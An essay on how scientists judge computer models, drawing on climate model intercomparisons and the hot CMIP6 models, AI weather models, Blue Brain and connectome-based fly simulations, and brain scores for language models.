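In a model intercomparison, many research centres run the same experiments, so differences in the results come mainly from differences between the models. The largest series of these is the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). If one model disagrees with the rest, its developers can start looking for an error where its results differ. If all the models agree with each other and with the observations, scientists often attribute the agreement to the physics the models share.

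That conclusion is weaker when the models also share code. Suppose four teams have each modeled clouds incorrectly, and each model still has a 50% chance of giving a particular result. If the teams worked independently, all four models would give that result by accident only about 6% of the time. If they all use the same cloud code, and that code determines the result, all four will give it 50% of the time, and the last three models add no evidence to the first. Real cases lie somewhere between these two extremes. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022), a guest article by climate scientists, mentions clear evidence that the models in CMIP are not truly independent.

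For years the IPCC nevertheless based its projections mainly on an average that counted every model equally, a practice known as "model democracy". This worked fairly well while the models' sensitivities agreed with other evidence, but many models in the sixth phase, CMIP6, had sensitivities that disagreed with it. The IPCC had concluded from past climates, recent observations and studies of individual processes that doubling carbon dioxide would probably cause 2.5 to 4 °C of warming. However, 18% of the CMIP6 models had a sensitivity above 5 °C, and 27% were more sensitive than any model in the previous phase.

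*When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), a conference paper in the philosophy of science, notes that these models came from respected centres, represented physical processes in sophisticated ways and did well on many measures. Their developers thought them at least as good as earlier versions. However, the most sensitive ones tended to reproduce past temperatures poorly, and those that scientists tested on the last ice age also simulated that period poorly.

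The IPCC gave less weight to models that fitted past warming badly, and combined the result with a simple model that used the independent estimate of sensitivity. Its projections for 2100 were 0.2 to 0.7 °C lower than the plain average of the models, depending on the emissions scenario. Carbon Brief suggests that other researchers could more easily leave out models that warm by less than 1.4 °C or more than 2.2 °C by the time gradually rising carbon dioxide has doubled. This removes about 40% of the models and gives nearly the same global temperatures as the IPCC's method.

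Researchers kept the hot models for other uses, judging them by their adequacy for each purpose. A planner who wants to know how bad an unlikely outcome could be may need a very sensitive model. Someone studying a world at 2 °C of warming can use each model's results from the time it reaches 2 °C. The hot models reach 2 °C sooner, but they may simulate that world as well as the others do. This method works less well for anything that depends on how fast the warming happened or where the aerosols were. Uncertainty about drought risk in the North American southwest has little to do with sensitivity, so excluding hot models there could throw away good information.

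### Tracing an error to a part

Knowing that a model is too sensitive doesn't tell its developers what to fix. O'Loughlin and colleagues distinguish three ways scientists can understand a model. Instrumental understanding is knowing how well it performs, for example its error rate on a test. Statistical understanding is knowing how its outputs depend on its inputs. Component-level understanding is being able to attribute its success or failure to a part of the model.

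One example of component-level understanding is a 1995 study by Peter Gleckler and colleagues. Ocean currents carry heat from the tropics towards the poles, but the atmospheric models of the time implied that some of the heat in the southern hemisphere flowed north, towards the equator. Gleckler's team suspected that the error came from how the models represented clouds, because the models were known to disagree about how clouds affect sunlight and heat. When the team replaced the models' estimates of this effect with satellite-era observations and kept everything else the same, the recalculated heat flow was towards the pole. The correction also made physical sense, because clouds help determine how much energy reaches the sea.

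A similar substitution helped explain one of the hot CMIP6 models, the American CESM2, which had a sensitivity above 5 °C and made the last ice age much too cold. In *LGM paleoclimate constraints inform cloud parameterizations and equilibrium climate sensitivity in CESM2* (2022), Zhu and colleagues swapped in different versions of the cloud formulas and traced the excessive cold to the new formulas for cloud droplets and ice. One suspected cause was an inappropriate limit on the number of ice particles in a cloud.

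O'Loughlin (2026), in *Earning Credibility in AI-Driven Climate Science*, argues that this kind of understanding is valuable because it lets scientists answer more questions about what would have happened if things had been different. For example, a scientist who knows only that CESM2 makes ice ages too cold can predict that it will do so again, while one who has traced the problem to cloud ice can also predict the effect of changing the ice formula.

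In *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism* (2010), Winsberg and the philosopher Johannes Lenhard argue that such understanding is extremely hard, and perhaps impossible, to get for complex climate models. These models consist of modules for the atmosphere, ocean, ice and so on, but Lenhard and Winsberg call this modularity "fuzzy" because the modules exchange information continually as the model runs. The result comes from their interaction, so nobody can work it out by adding up what each module contributes separately. Developers also write and test each new piece of code in a model that already has certain faults, and the new code may include quick fixes that work only in combination with those faults.

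Suppose that the low-sensitivity model in the invented example is correct, so the high-sensitivity model has two errors. If its developers correct the sensitivity alone, they get (2.0 − 1.2) × 0.5, or 0.4 °C of past warming. If they correct the aerosols alone, they get (2.0 − 0.4) × 1.0, or 1.6 °C. Each correction improves the model but worsens its match with observed warming, so a team testing one change at a time might reject both. Something like this may have happened with the CMIP6 models. According to *Fixing High-ECS Models* (2022), their clouds had become more realistic while their sensitivity became less so. The conference paper also warns that repairing the clouds might work only because of compensating factors elsewhere in the model.

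O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, thinks Lenhard and Winsberg are too pessimistic about tracing errors to parts of a model. They admit that scientists have tracked down some errors. They also want to know how much each part contributes to an error, but it is unclear what they would count as success, since a sceptic can always reply that some other part might contribute too. Their evidence comes from comparisons of dozens of models, where diagnosis may be difficult because nobody knows all the models well. Scientists working on a single model have done better. When new emissions data made one model too warm, its developers ran it nearly 300 times in different configurations and found that the main cause was the way it produced clouds.

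O'Loughlin is right that developers can find errors, and do so often enough to improve their models. But even in his examples, substitution alone can show only that changing the cloud formula changes the result in this model, with everything else as it is. To show that the new formula is closer to how clouds behave, scientists also need observations of clouds, a physical explanation, or both, as Gleckler's team had. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Earth System Modeling* (Gramelsberger, Lenhard and Parker, 2020), Lenhard himself allows a more modest kind of understanding. He says that modellers can get a feel for how their model behaves, rather like an engineer who tunes a machine, even if they can't derive the behaviour from theory.

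### Have AI weather models learned physics?

Programmers write the laws of motion and heat into conventional weather models, as they do with climate models. AI weather models are neural networks that learn from decades of past weather to predict the atmosphere's next state from its present one, and they contain no such laws unless someone builds them in. They may have learned how the atmosphere works or only what usually comes next. Ordinary forecasts can't show which, because a model that had learned either one would do well in ordinary weather.

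Researchers began testing this on models from 2022 and 2023. Hakim and Masanam, in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep Learning Weather Prediction Model* (2024), started Huawei's Pangu-Weather from the average atmosphere for a season, which contains no weather and never occurs in nature. They then added simple disturbances. Heating part of the tropics set off waves of the kind that theory predicts, and a small disturbance in the middle latitudes grew into a storm with a realistic structure. The model could not have done this by reproducing a similar day from its training data, since there had never been one. This is good evidence that the network had learned some general relationships between wind, pressure and temperature, although the agreement with theory was mostly qualitative.

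In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2023), Selz and Craig tested whether the same model responds realistically to tiny changes in the starting conditions. In the real atmosphere, such changes grow very quickly at first, especially around thunderstorms, which is why even nearly perfect measurements would not allow detailed forecasts months ahead. In Pangu-Weather, very small changes grew much too slowly. Someone who relied on the model would wrongly conclude that better measurements could extend forecasts without limit. The model behaved much more realistically with errors as large as those in today's measurements, so a forecaster would probably never notice the problem.

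In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained versions of FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, on data without any tropical cyclones of category 3 or above, then tested them on category 5 storms. The forecasts were consistently too weak. But when they removed the strong storms from only one ocean, the model could still forecast strong storms there, apparently by applying what it had learned from storms in other oceans.

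A model's design can affect how accurate it is in new conditions. O'Loughlin and colleagues describe work by Tom Beucler and others, who trained three neural networks to imitate the effect of storm clouds in a simulated climate. The first was not required to conserve energy and water, the second was penalized in training for violating conservation, and the third had layers that made violations impossible. The unconstrained network was the most accurate in the climate it was trained on, but both of the others did better in a climate 4 °C warmer. Choosing a network by its accuracy in the original climate would therefore have meant picking the wrong one for studying global warming.

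In another case, researchers traced a failure to a component of the network. An AI weather model from 2022 became unstable in forecasts longer than about ten days. Its developers suspected the Fourier transform, a mathematical step that treated the map of the Earth as flat and joined at its edges, an assumption that fails badly at the poles. In 2023 Boris Bonev and colleagues replaced it with a version designed for a sphere, and the new model stayed stable for up to a year. This is component-level understanding of an AI model, but people had designed that component, and finding out what the network learned in training is harder.

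In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began using its AI model, AIFS, for everyday forecasting alongside its physics-based model, and reported that AIFS was up to 20% better on some measures. The earlier physical tests were run on models with different designs and training, so they do not show how AIFS or other recent models would behave. Higgs (2026), writing on a University of Reading blog, says AI forecasts are generally about as accurate as conventional ones and take much less computing time. But he treats it as an open question whether the models' internal logic makes physical sense or relies on shortcuts that could fail in unfamiliar weather.

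Higgs suggests borrowing a method from conventional forecasting. Forecasters have long calculated how much a small change in each starting value, such as the temperature over one part of the Atlantic, would alter a forecast. Researchers can do the same calculation for a neural network and compare the results. If a storm's predicted strength depended on the air upstream in the physics-based model but on something irrelevant in the network, they would have reason to suspect that the network was using a shortcut. Agreement would be harder to interpret, because in O'Loughlin's terms the method gives only statistical understanding. It relates inputs to outputs, and two models can depend on the same inputs while working differently inside.

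## Does a brain simulation with lifelike activity explain the brain?

The Blue Brain Project, a Swiss research programme led by the neuroscientist Henry Markram, tried to simulate brain tissue from the bottom up. Its researchers measured as many cells and connections as they could, worked out rules for filling in the rest, and used a supercomputer to calculate how the tissue would behave. They did not train the simulation to produce lifelike activity, so when it did, this looked like good evidence that they had modelled the cells and connections correctly.

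### Building a piece of cortex from its parts

*Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) describes a virtual block of rat cortex of about 0.3 cubic millimetres. It represents the area that receives touch signals from the hind leg in two-week-old rats. The block's 31,000 or so neurons form 8 million connections through 37 million synapses, the contact points where one neuron passes signals to another.

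The team had recorded from more than 14,000 neurons in slices of rat brain. Of these, 2,052 had taken up enough stain for experts to classify them by shape, and the team traced 1,009 in three dimensions. Supplemented by the literature, this work gave 55 types. Slicing cuts off branches, so software regrew the missing ends, then made extra copies of the neurons with slightly different branch angles and lengths. The team placed the neurons in the block at the densities they had counted in real tissue.

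A neuron's firing depends on its ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through its membrane. Since the team didn't know how many channels of each kind a neuron had, a program tried different densities of 13 kinds until the virtual neuron fired like real ones of its type. The team then tested the resulting virtual neurons with new stimuli and kept about 40% of the neurons. Combining shapes with firing patterns gave 207 types of neuron.

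No map of the connections existed, so the team had to infer them. A program found every place where one neuron's axon (its output fibre) passed close enough to another's dendrites (its input branches) for a synapse to form. It found about 638 million, far more than the number of synapses in real tissue. The program then deleted contacts according to a set of rules until the spacing of synapses and the number per connection matched measurements, which left about one in seventeen.

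Connection strengths were even harder to set, because the block has 1,941 kinds of connection and experimenters had measured very few. When the team gave nine kinds their published strengths, the simulated signals were too weak. The team suspected a known fault in the measuring technique and raised the strengths until the signals matched the measured ones. They roughly tripled the strengths of excitatory synapses, which make the receiving neuron more likely to fire, and doubled those of inhibitory synapses, which make it less likely to fire. They gave the other kinds averages of the corrected values. For ten kinds that the team had not used in making the correction, the correlation between simulated and measured signals was 0.6.

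### Comparing the block with real brains

The model closely matched some anatomical measurements. It implied a total of 184 million synapses in a block of this size, including those on fibres that enter from outside, and a separate count with an electron microscope gave 182 million.

To check the activity, the team simulated several published experiments on living animals without changing the model's parameters, a strategy they called "zero tweak". In one, they sent a single pulse down 60 incoming fibres to imitate the flick of a whisker. As in anaesthetised rats, most neurons that responded did so within 10 to 20 milliseconds, and inhibitory neurons generally responded first. However, fewer neurons reduced their firing than in the rats. In another experiment, some virtual neurons fired in step with the surrounding population while others fired more independently, as in living cortex, although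 slightly too many fired in step. The model did not reproduce the alternation between active and quiet periods that experimenters often see in living animals. Markram and colleagues think this alternation may require signals from other parts of the brain.

The team had to choose a calcium level for these simulations. The virtual neurons fire in synchronised bursts when the surrounding fluid contains a lot of calcium, and irregularly when it contains less. The matches appeared only near the switch between these states, typically at a concentration of 1.25 millimolar. Published measurements from living brains are mostly between 0.9 and 1.1 millimolar, rising to 1.2 or 1.3 as an animal falls asleep. Markram and colleagues infer that living cortex operates near the switch. That is possible, but they might also have drawn this conclusion simply because the model worked at that setting.

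They were surprised that the model did so well, since many of the recordings came from adult animals, other areas of cortex and sometimes other species. They concluded that the matching activity must arise from fundamental properties of cortex. This may be right, but if a model of a young rat's hind-leg area also matches recordings from quite different tissue, the match can't depend much on the details peculiar to that area. The match is therefore weaker evidence that the model has those details right.

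A similar problem affects the project's later model of 4.2 million neurons, which Isbister and colleagues describe. It represents touch cortex outside the barrel field, the part that handles whiskers. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) points out that the model's makers nevertheless tested it with simulated whisker movements, and that other tests used stimuli characteristic of visual cortex. Some of the data for checking the model therefore came from areas other than the one it represents. The model's makers also suppressed chosen neurons in it and reproduced the effects of switching off neurons in animals. That test is more demanding because the model has to respond correctly to a change.

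### Similar rhythms from very different circuits

Circuits with very different parts can produce nearly the same activity, which neuroscientists call degeneracy. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) measured the extent of this degeneracy in a much smaller circuit that helps control a lobster's stomach. Its neurons fire in bursts in a fixed order and repeat the sequence about every one and a half seconds, a pattern called the pyloric rhythm.

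They reduced the circuit to three model neurons and seven synapses. Four synapses could have any of five strengths, and three could have any of six. The strengths ranged from zero to enough to more or less dictate the receiving neuron's voltage. Two of the neurons came in five versions and the other in six, with different mixtures of ion channels. The number of possible circuits was therefore

5⁴ × 6³ × 5² × 6 = 20,250,000

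Prinz and colleagues simulated all of them. In 4,047,375, or 20%, the neurons fired in the right order. The researchers then applied a stricter test based on recordings from 99 lobsters. To pass, a circuit had to be within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average on 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst. Only 452,516 circuits passed, or 2.2% of the total.

These circuits had little in common. They included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses appeared at every strength from zero to the maximum. Even among circuits whose rhythms differed by less than 10% on every feature, most synapses covered the whole range.

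Matching the rhythm did rule out almost 98% of the candidates. It also showed that one synapse, between the two neurons that follow the pacemaker, has to be weak, as it is in real lobsters. But a researcher who had built only one of the 452,516 successful circuits would have found that it matched a lobster's rhythm very well, and would have had no way to tell which features of the circuit the rhythm depended on.

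Prinz and colleagues think that lobsters may differ from one another in the same way, each producing a good rhythm with its own combination of strengths. If so, there is no single correct set of numbers, and a model that averages many animals might not match any of them. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, question whether a database of simulated circuits can show how much real ones vary. But even if lobsters turn out to be very alike inside, a modeller could not work out those internal details from the rhythm alone.

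One remedy is to work with many versions of a model and look for results that hold across them. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, a later study of the same circuit, used 100 versions with different parameters and similar output. The Blue Brain team also built 42 versions of its block, using measurements from five rats and their average, and the switch between synchronised and irregular firing appeared in all of them. However, all 42 used the same wiring rules, so they would share any mistake in those rules.

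### What critics and defenders disagree about

Zanichelli and colleagues apply this point to Blue Brain, citing later work by Eve Marder, one of the lobster researchers. Even if the simulation's activity resembles activity recorded in experiments, other combinations of neurons and synapses might have produced it too. They also cite the neuroscientist Yves Frégnac, who objects that the project's method of inferring its wiring yields "realistic instantiations of possible connectomes". A connectome is a complete map of the connections in a nervous system. The simulated wiring is statistically plausible, but nobody has observed that exact wiring in a rat.

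The lobster result doesn't apply directly to Blue Brain. Prinz and colleagues let every strength vary freely, while Markram and colleagues used measurements of cells where they could and checked the model at several stages. This rules out many alternatives, but many must remain, because experiments have covered perhaps 20 of the 1,941 kinds of connection. *Computational modeling reveals biological mechanisms underlying the whisker flick EEG* addresses part of this problem by using two versions of the later model, one of them rewired, so that researchers can see which of their conclusions depend on the wiring.

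Einevoll, Destexhe and colleagues (2019), in *The scientific case for brain simulations*, defend large simulations without claiming that a match with data proves a model right. All ten authors took part in the Human Brain Project, a large European programme, and one also worked at Blue Brain. They distinguish a model from a simulator, the software that runs it. Newton needed calculus to work out which orbits his law of gravity implied, but calculus was not part of the law. It could also have shown that the law was wrong. Similarly, a simulator lets researchers work out what any proposed model of a brain network implies. They treat each model as a hypothesis and call the early ones "plausible skeleton models". They expect a group of similar models to do about equally well, and new experiments to narrow the group.

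They also don't think that more detail always makes a model more realistic. Models that treat a neuron as a single point, ignoring its shape, can reproduce recorded firing extremely well. But they do want simulations to predict several kinds of measurement at once, including electrical signals recorded from the scalp. An Allen Institute model of mouse visual cortex, which Zanichelli and colleagues describe, shows why this is useful. Its makers had adjusted its connections until its firing matched recordings. Researchers later compared it with measurements of electric currents in the tissue and found that it didn't fit. They then improved the model by changing connection strengths and adding feedback.

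This defence accepts much of what the critics say about matches. The two sides still disagree, largely about whether to build expensive, detailed models before anyone knows which details matter. Einevoll and colleagues think that networks of this size are too complicated to understand without mathematical models, so researchers have to start somewhere. They add that a model can be useful without being right, because researchers know everything that happens inside a simulation and can use it to check whether their methods for analysing brain recordings give correct answers.

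Making a simulation bigger doesn't settle whether it explains the brain. The Allen Institute's 2025 mouse cortex has about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and runs on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The researchers behind it have shown that a computer can handle a model of this size, but they say that running such a model does not make it complete or accurate. The main thing modellers now lack is data. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, data on both the wiring and the activity of the same animal's brain are exceptionally rare.

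### The uploaded fly and the digital sphinx

In early March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly controlled by a simulated brain. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the simulated brain had more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, mapped from electron microscope images of a real fly brain. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, called the result "a real uploaded animal", according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026).

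Zanichelli and colleagues had already distinguished simulation from emulation. A simulation matches its target's outputs but may do so by other means, while an emulation matches them by reproducing the same internal causes at some chosen level of detail. An uploaded fly would have to be an emulation, but a video shows only outputs, which a simulation could also produce.

Neuroscientists soon objected. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asks how the brain could control the body when Eon seemed to have no model of a spinal cord, and where the data and the write-up were. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, called for agreed standards of success. On 10 March Eon Systems published a technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which describes the fly as "very much a work-in-progress" and credits the published models it builds on. In The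 Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of the State of Brain Emulation report, agreed that the virtual fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and said he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

According to The Transmitter, Eon had used deep reinforcement learning to link a fly connectome with models of the fly's body and part of its visual system. In this method, a neural network tries out actions, and training reinforces those that earn a reward, in this case for moving like a walking fly. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, said that any random network connected to the body in this way might walk. Because Eon had not published the details, he could not tell whether its model was any more accurate than a random one.

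In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Bingni Brunton, John Tuthill and colleagues at the University of Washington demonstrated this problem by connecting a virtual fly's body to the wiring of a nematode worm, which has 302 neurons and no legs. They had been working on the demonstration since December and released it about two weeks after Eon's announcement.

The body had 148 sensors, which measured its joint angles and how fast they were changing. These signals reached the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random connections, so a signal about a leg might arrive at a neuron that detects chemicals. Activity then spread through the worm's network. A separate artificial neural network converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the 42 motors in the fly's legs. Reinforcement learning trained this artificial network to imitate the recorded movements of real flies.

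Only that last network learned. The worm's synapses and the random connections from the sensors did not change. The fly still walked very realistically, with the right joint movements and coordination between its legs. The activity of the worm's neurons also rose and fell in cycles, because each step sent the neurons the same signals again. Someone who saw only those cycles might well have thought they came from a walking circuit.

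This is enough to show that realistic walking is poor evidence that a model's brain works like a fly's. Brunton and colleagues also argue, but did not test, the stronger claim that a randomly connected network could have done the worm's job equally well. The reviewers at *eLife* asked them to replace the worm's wiring with a random network, shuffle its connections, or try some other simple system. *eLife* published the unrevised version with these reviews, and it contains none of those controls.

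The missing controls matter because the worm's wiring may have helped. Worms wriggle rhythmically and flies walk rhythmically, so training may have made use of a rhythm that the worm's circuit produces naturally. One reviewer suspected that the trick would be harder to repeat for behaviour such as visual navigation. The same reviewer asked how the researchers could have known that their model was useless if they had put a fly's brain in the middle instead of a worm's. A random network would help to answer this too. If it walked as well as the fly's wiring, the walking would be no evidence that the wiring was doing anything special. (Researchers who look for concepts in language models can use networks with random weights in much the same way.)

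Janne Lappalainen and others made this kind of comparison for part of the fly's visual system. Their model, described by Zanichelli and colleagues, has about 45,000 neurons connected according to electron microscope data. The researchers trained it to detect motion in film clips, and it reproduced known properties of real neurons, such as responding most strongly to motion in particular directions. When they removed parts of the biological information, the model's success proved to depend strongly on the correct wiring and on which synapses were excitatory or inhibitory. This is much better evidence that the wiring matters than good performance alone.

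### Predictions that could have failed

Shiu's earlier work shows how much a fairly simple simulation can teach. In a 2024 study that Zanichelli and colleagues summarise, he and others simulated more than 127,000 neurons of a fly's brain, using connections from a connectome. They left out the neurons' spontaneous firing and most of their chemistry, and fitted only one number, which set the strength of all the synapses. They chose that number so that stimulating sugar-sensing neurons would strongly activate a motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts.

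The researchers then used the model to predict the effects of activating or silencing particular neurons involved in feeding and grooming, and compared the predictions with experiments on real flies. The predictions were correct in 91% of 164 cases. The simulations also suggested that a little-understood group of taste neurons inhibits feeding. The 91% is less impressive if a cruder model would have done almost as well, but the model had only one adjustable number, which left little room to fit the answers in advance. These results are evidence about feeding and grooming, and don't show that the same wiring would make a fly walk.

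The Blue Brain model was also useful because it exposed a conflict between published measurements. Earlier studies had found between 40,000 and 80,000 neurons per cubic millimetre of cortex, too few to account for the number of synapses. The team counted again in new tissue and found about 109,000.

The simulation also correctly predicted a change in activity. Experimenters usually keep slices of brain in fluid with about twice as much calcium as a living brain has. At that level the simulated slice fired in slow, synchronised bursts, and when the team lowered the calcium, it fired irregularly instead. They then lowered the calcium around real slices and saw the same change. This supports their explanation that less calcium weakens excitation more than inhibition. It is little evidence for the 207 types of neuron, because much simpler models also switch between such states when the balance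 of excitation and inhibition changes.

To test the detail, researchers need predictions that depend on it, and the Blue Brain model makes several. Blocking its upper layers pushed it towards synchronised bursts, and blocking the deeper layers had the opposite effect. Silencing basket cells, inhibitory neurons that contact other neurons on or near the cell body, pushed it towards bursts more strongly than silencing other inhibitory neurons did. Experimenters can use light to silence chosen types of neuron in living animals, so they could test at least some of these predictions. If the detailed model predicted the results correctly and a model without separate cell types did not, that would be a good reason to think the cell types do in the cortex what they do in the simulation.

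## What does it show if an AI system's activity resembles brain recordings?

The makers of the virtual cortex and the virtual fly began with measurements of real brains. Developers of language models generally don't use such measurements, but the models' activations can still predict the brain activity of people who read or hear the same text. Researchers call the accuracy of these predictions a brain score. Some have taken high scores as evidence that language models and brains process language in similar ways.

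### How researchers calculate a brain score

The best-known scores come from *The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021), which used three existing sets of brain recordings. One set came from people reading short passages and another from people listening to stories. Both were recorded with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of brain called voxels. The third set came from electrodes on the surface of the brain while people read single sentences.

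The team gave each language model the same text and saved its activations. For every voxel, electrode or brain region, they then fitted a formula

predicted response = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

in which a₁ to aₖ are the activations in one layer and w₁ to wₖ are adjustable weights. They chose the weights using part of the text, predicted the brain's responses to the rest, and calculated the correlation between the predicted and recorded responses. (A probe reads a concept from activations in much the same way.)

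No model could reach a correlation of 1, because a person's brain responds a little differently each time to the same sentence, and the equipment adds noise of its own. The noise ceiling is the highest correlation that a model could achieve with such data. For the simplest case, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, give it as

noise ceiling = √(S / (S + N/n))

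where S is the variance that the text causes in the response, N is the variance from noise, and n is the number of repetitions that researchers average. If the noise has nine times the variance of the signal, the ceiling is √(1/10), or 0.32, for a single reading and √(1/4), or 0.5, for the average of three. The brain score is the correlation divided by the ceiling, so a correlation of 0.24 under a ceiling of 0.32 gives a score of 75%.

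Schrimpf and colleagues tested 43 models. The best overall, OpenAI's GPT-2 XL, scored close to 100% on the passages and sentences and 32% on the stories. Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to score higher, and the team concluded from this that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction too. Even before training, with random weights, GPT-2 XL averaged about 51%. The team took this as a sign that the network's architecture contributes to its resemblance to the brain.

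A score of 100% is less impressive than it sounds, because the estimated ceiling for the passages was 0.32, and a correlation of that size accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the recordings. The true ceiling may also have been higher. Maier and colleagues, who include Schrimpf, found that common methods, including the one Schrimpf's team introduced in 2021, tend to underestimate the ceiling when the repetitions come from different people. If the true ceiling were 0.5, a score of 100% would fall to 64%. When researchers know only a lower bound for the ceiling, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting a range that starts at the raw correlation. For GPT-2 XL on the passages, that range would be roughly 0.32 to 1.

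### What else could predict the recordings?

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed the same three datasets, and Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, extended the work to many more models. They first examined how Schrimpf's team had chosen which text to hold back for testing. The team had shuffled the text, so the formula might learn from three sentences of a passage and then be tested on the fourth. But brain recordings change slowly, so responses to neighbouring sentences resemble each other whatever the sentences say. The formula could therefore do well on a test sentence just because it had learned from the responses to that sentence's neighbours.

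To test how much this mattered, the critics built a comparison model with no information about language. Its activations were similar for moments close together in time and unrelated for different passages. With shuffled data, it predicted the recordings about as well as GPT-2 XL or better in all three datasets. When the critics held back whole passages or stories instead, its score necessarily fell to zero, and GPT-2 XL's score fell too, but not to zero. The link between brain scores and next-word prediction disappeared among models that take a word's context into account.

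Hadidi and colleagues then tested what explained the remaining score. They combined the position of a word or sentence in the text, the number of words, and, for the passages, GloVe, an older system that gives each word the same list of numbers in every context. In every dataset, these simple features accounted for more than 80% of what GPT-2 XL could explain. Adding GPT-2 XL to them significantly improved the predictions for only about 3.4% of voxels in the passage data and 4.7% of electrodes in the sentence data.

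Position and number of words accounted for over 98% of the untrained network's brain score. Feghhi and colleagues explained how a random network's activations come to reflect sentence length. In each layer, GPT-2 XL applies a simple rule that turns numbers averaging zero into numbers averaging slightly more than zero, so when researchers add up the activations for all the words in a sentence, a longer sentence gives a larger total. The untrained network serves as a null model, a comparison system known to lack the claimed mechanism. Its result shows that a model can get a respectable brain score without having learned anything.

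Position may still be a meaningful feature, though. In the sentence recordings, activity at many electrodes grows from word to word as the reader builds up the meaning. A model that knows only a word's position can predict this growth, even if the brain is doing much more than counting words. Hadidi and colleagues say that their data can't distinguish between activity that tracks position and activity that reflects the building of meaning.

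### Do the scores hold up with better data?

Nastase, a neuroscientist who uses language models to study the brain, reviewed an earlier version of the Hadidi paper in *Open reviews* (2025). He agreed that shuffling had undermined the 2021 results but worried that people would then dismiss the whole field. The three datasets were small, with five to ten people each, and two of them used isolated sentences or short passages, unlike ordinary language. Larger studies, including one that scanned about 100 people, had also found that models better at predicting words were better at predicting brain activity. The published version of the paper makes similar concessions. Hadidi and colleagues found that only one of 28 studies using other datasets had shuffled its data.

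More recent work supports the view that trained language models predict something real in brain recordings. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports that models successfully predicted brain activity in people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, found that the correlations between model activations and brain recordings remain when researchers compress the activations into fewer numbers. This makes it less likely that the correlations come just from having so many weights to adjust.

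Perhaps the best recent evidence is that different models fit different parts of the brain. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) compares models specialised for six areas of cognition with fMRI recordings from three intensively studied listeners, 49 people who heard *The Little Prince*, and ten people who read short passages. The specialised models were better at predicting the brain systems associated with their own specialities. Slow drift or sentence length is unlikely to explain this, since either should help every model about equally.

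*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) reached a much more negative conclusion using a harder test. A model had to beat controls such as random features and its own activations shifted in time. It also had to reproduce the patterns of similarity between brains, lose the right predictions when Jia removed a candidate mechanism from its features, and come close to the agreement between one brain recording and another. None of the 146 final comparisons passed, although simulated data with a known signal did. But other teams routinely get positive correlations, and only 35 of Jia's 414 initial comparisons had one, so the problem may have been the model features or how Jia fitted them. Jia also used another person's brain recordings in place of a model, and even these failed a simplified version of the test in one of the three main datasets.

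### Pictures and captions

Fitting a formula with thousands of adjustable weights makes it much easier for a model to match brain recordings. Representational similarity analysis compares the two without such a formula. For every pair of pictures or sentences, researchers measure how much the brain's two responses differ and how much the network's two sets of activations differ, then correlate the two lists of differences. If a brain region responds similarly to a dog and a wolf but differently to a kettle, a matching network's activations will also be similar for the dog and the wolf but different for the kettle.

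*High-level visual representations in the human brain* uses this method to compare people looking at photographs with a language model reading captions of them. The model's activations matched activity in high-level visual areas, and whole captions gave a better match than averages of their separate words. The brain started with light on the retina and the model started with text, so they can't have followed the same steps, but they seem to have ended up with similar information about the scene.

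Networks that recognise objects in photographs achieved high brain scores years before language models did. Bowers and Malhotra (2023), in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, object that these networks account for almost none of the findings of psychology. Experimental psychologists typically change one thing about a picture at a time to find out what people's perception depends on, but a brain score usually comes from a collection of pictures that differ in many ways at once.

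Suppose a network identifies elephants by their wrinkled grey skin, while people rely mainly on their shape. In ordinary photographs the two go together, so the network's activations will predict the brain's response to elephants very well. A picture of an elephant-shaped balloon would reveal the difference. Bowers and Malhotra think a plausible model of human vision has to pass experiments like this first, and it is hard to see how a high brain score could make up for failing them.

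### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to build a model that does pass psychological experiments. They further trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on written transcripts of 160 experiments, in which about 60,000 participants made more than 10 million choices. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted new participants' choices better than specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments where the team compared them. It typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the option the person chose, compared with 57% for the specialised models and 56% for the original Llama.

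Binz and colleagues did not train Centaur on brain data, but they tested whether its activations had become better at predicting brain scans. In the main test, 94 people each made 300 choices in a game where one choice leads to a second and then perhaps to a reward. Centaur's activations predicted their brain activity consistently better than Llama's did. In the other test, which used scans of five people reading 1,000 sentences, the correlation improved by only 0.007, and the improvement was not statistically significant in any single layer.

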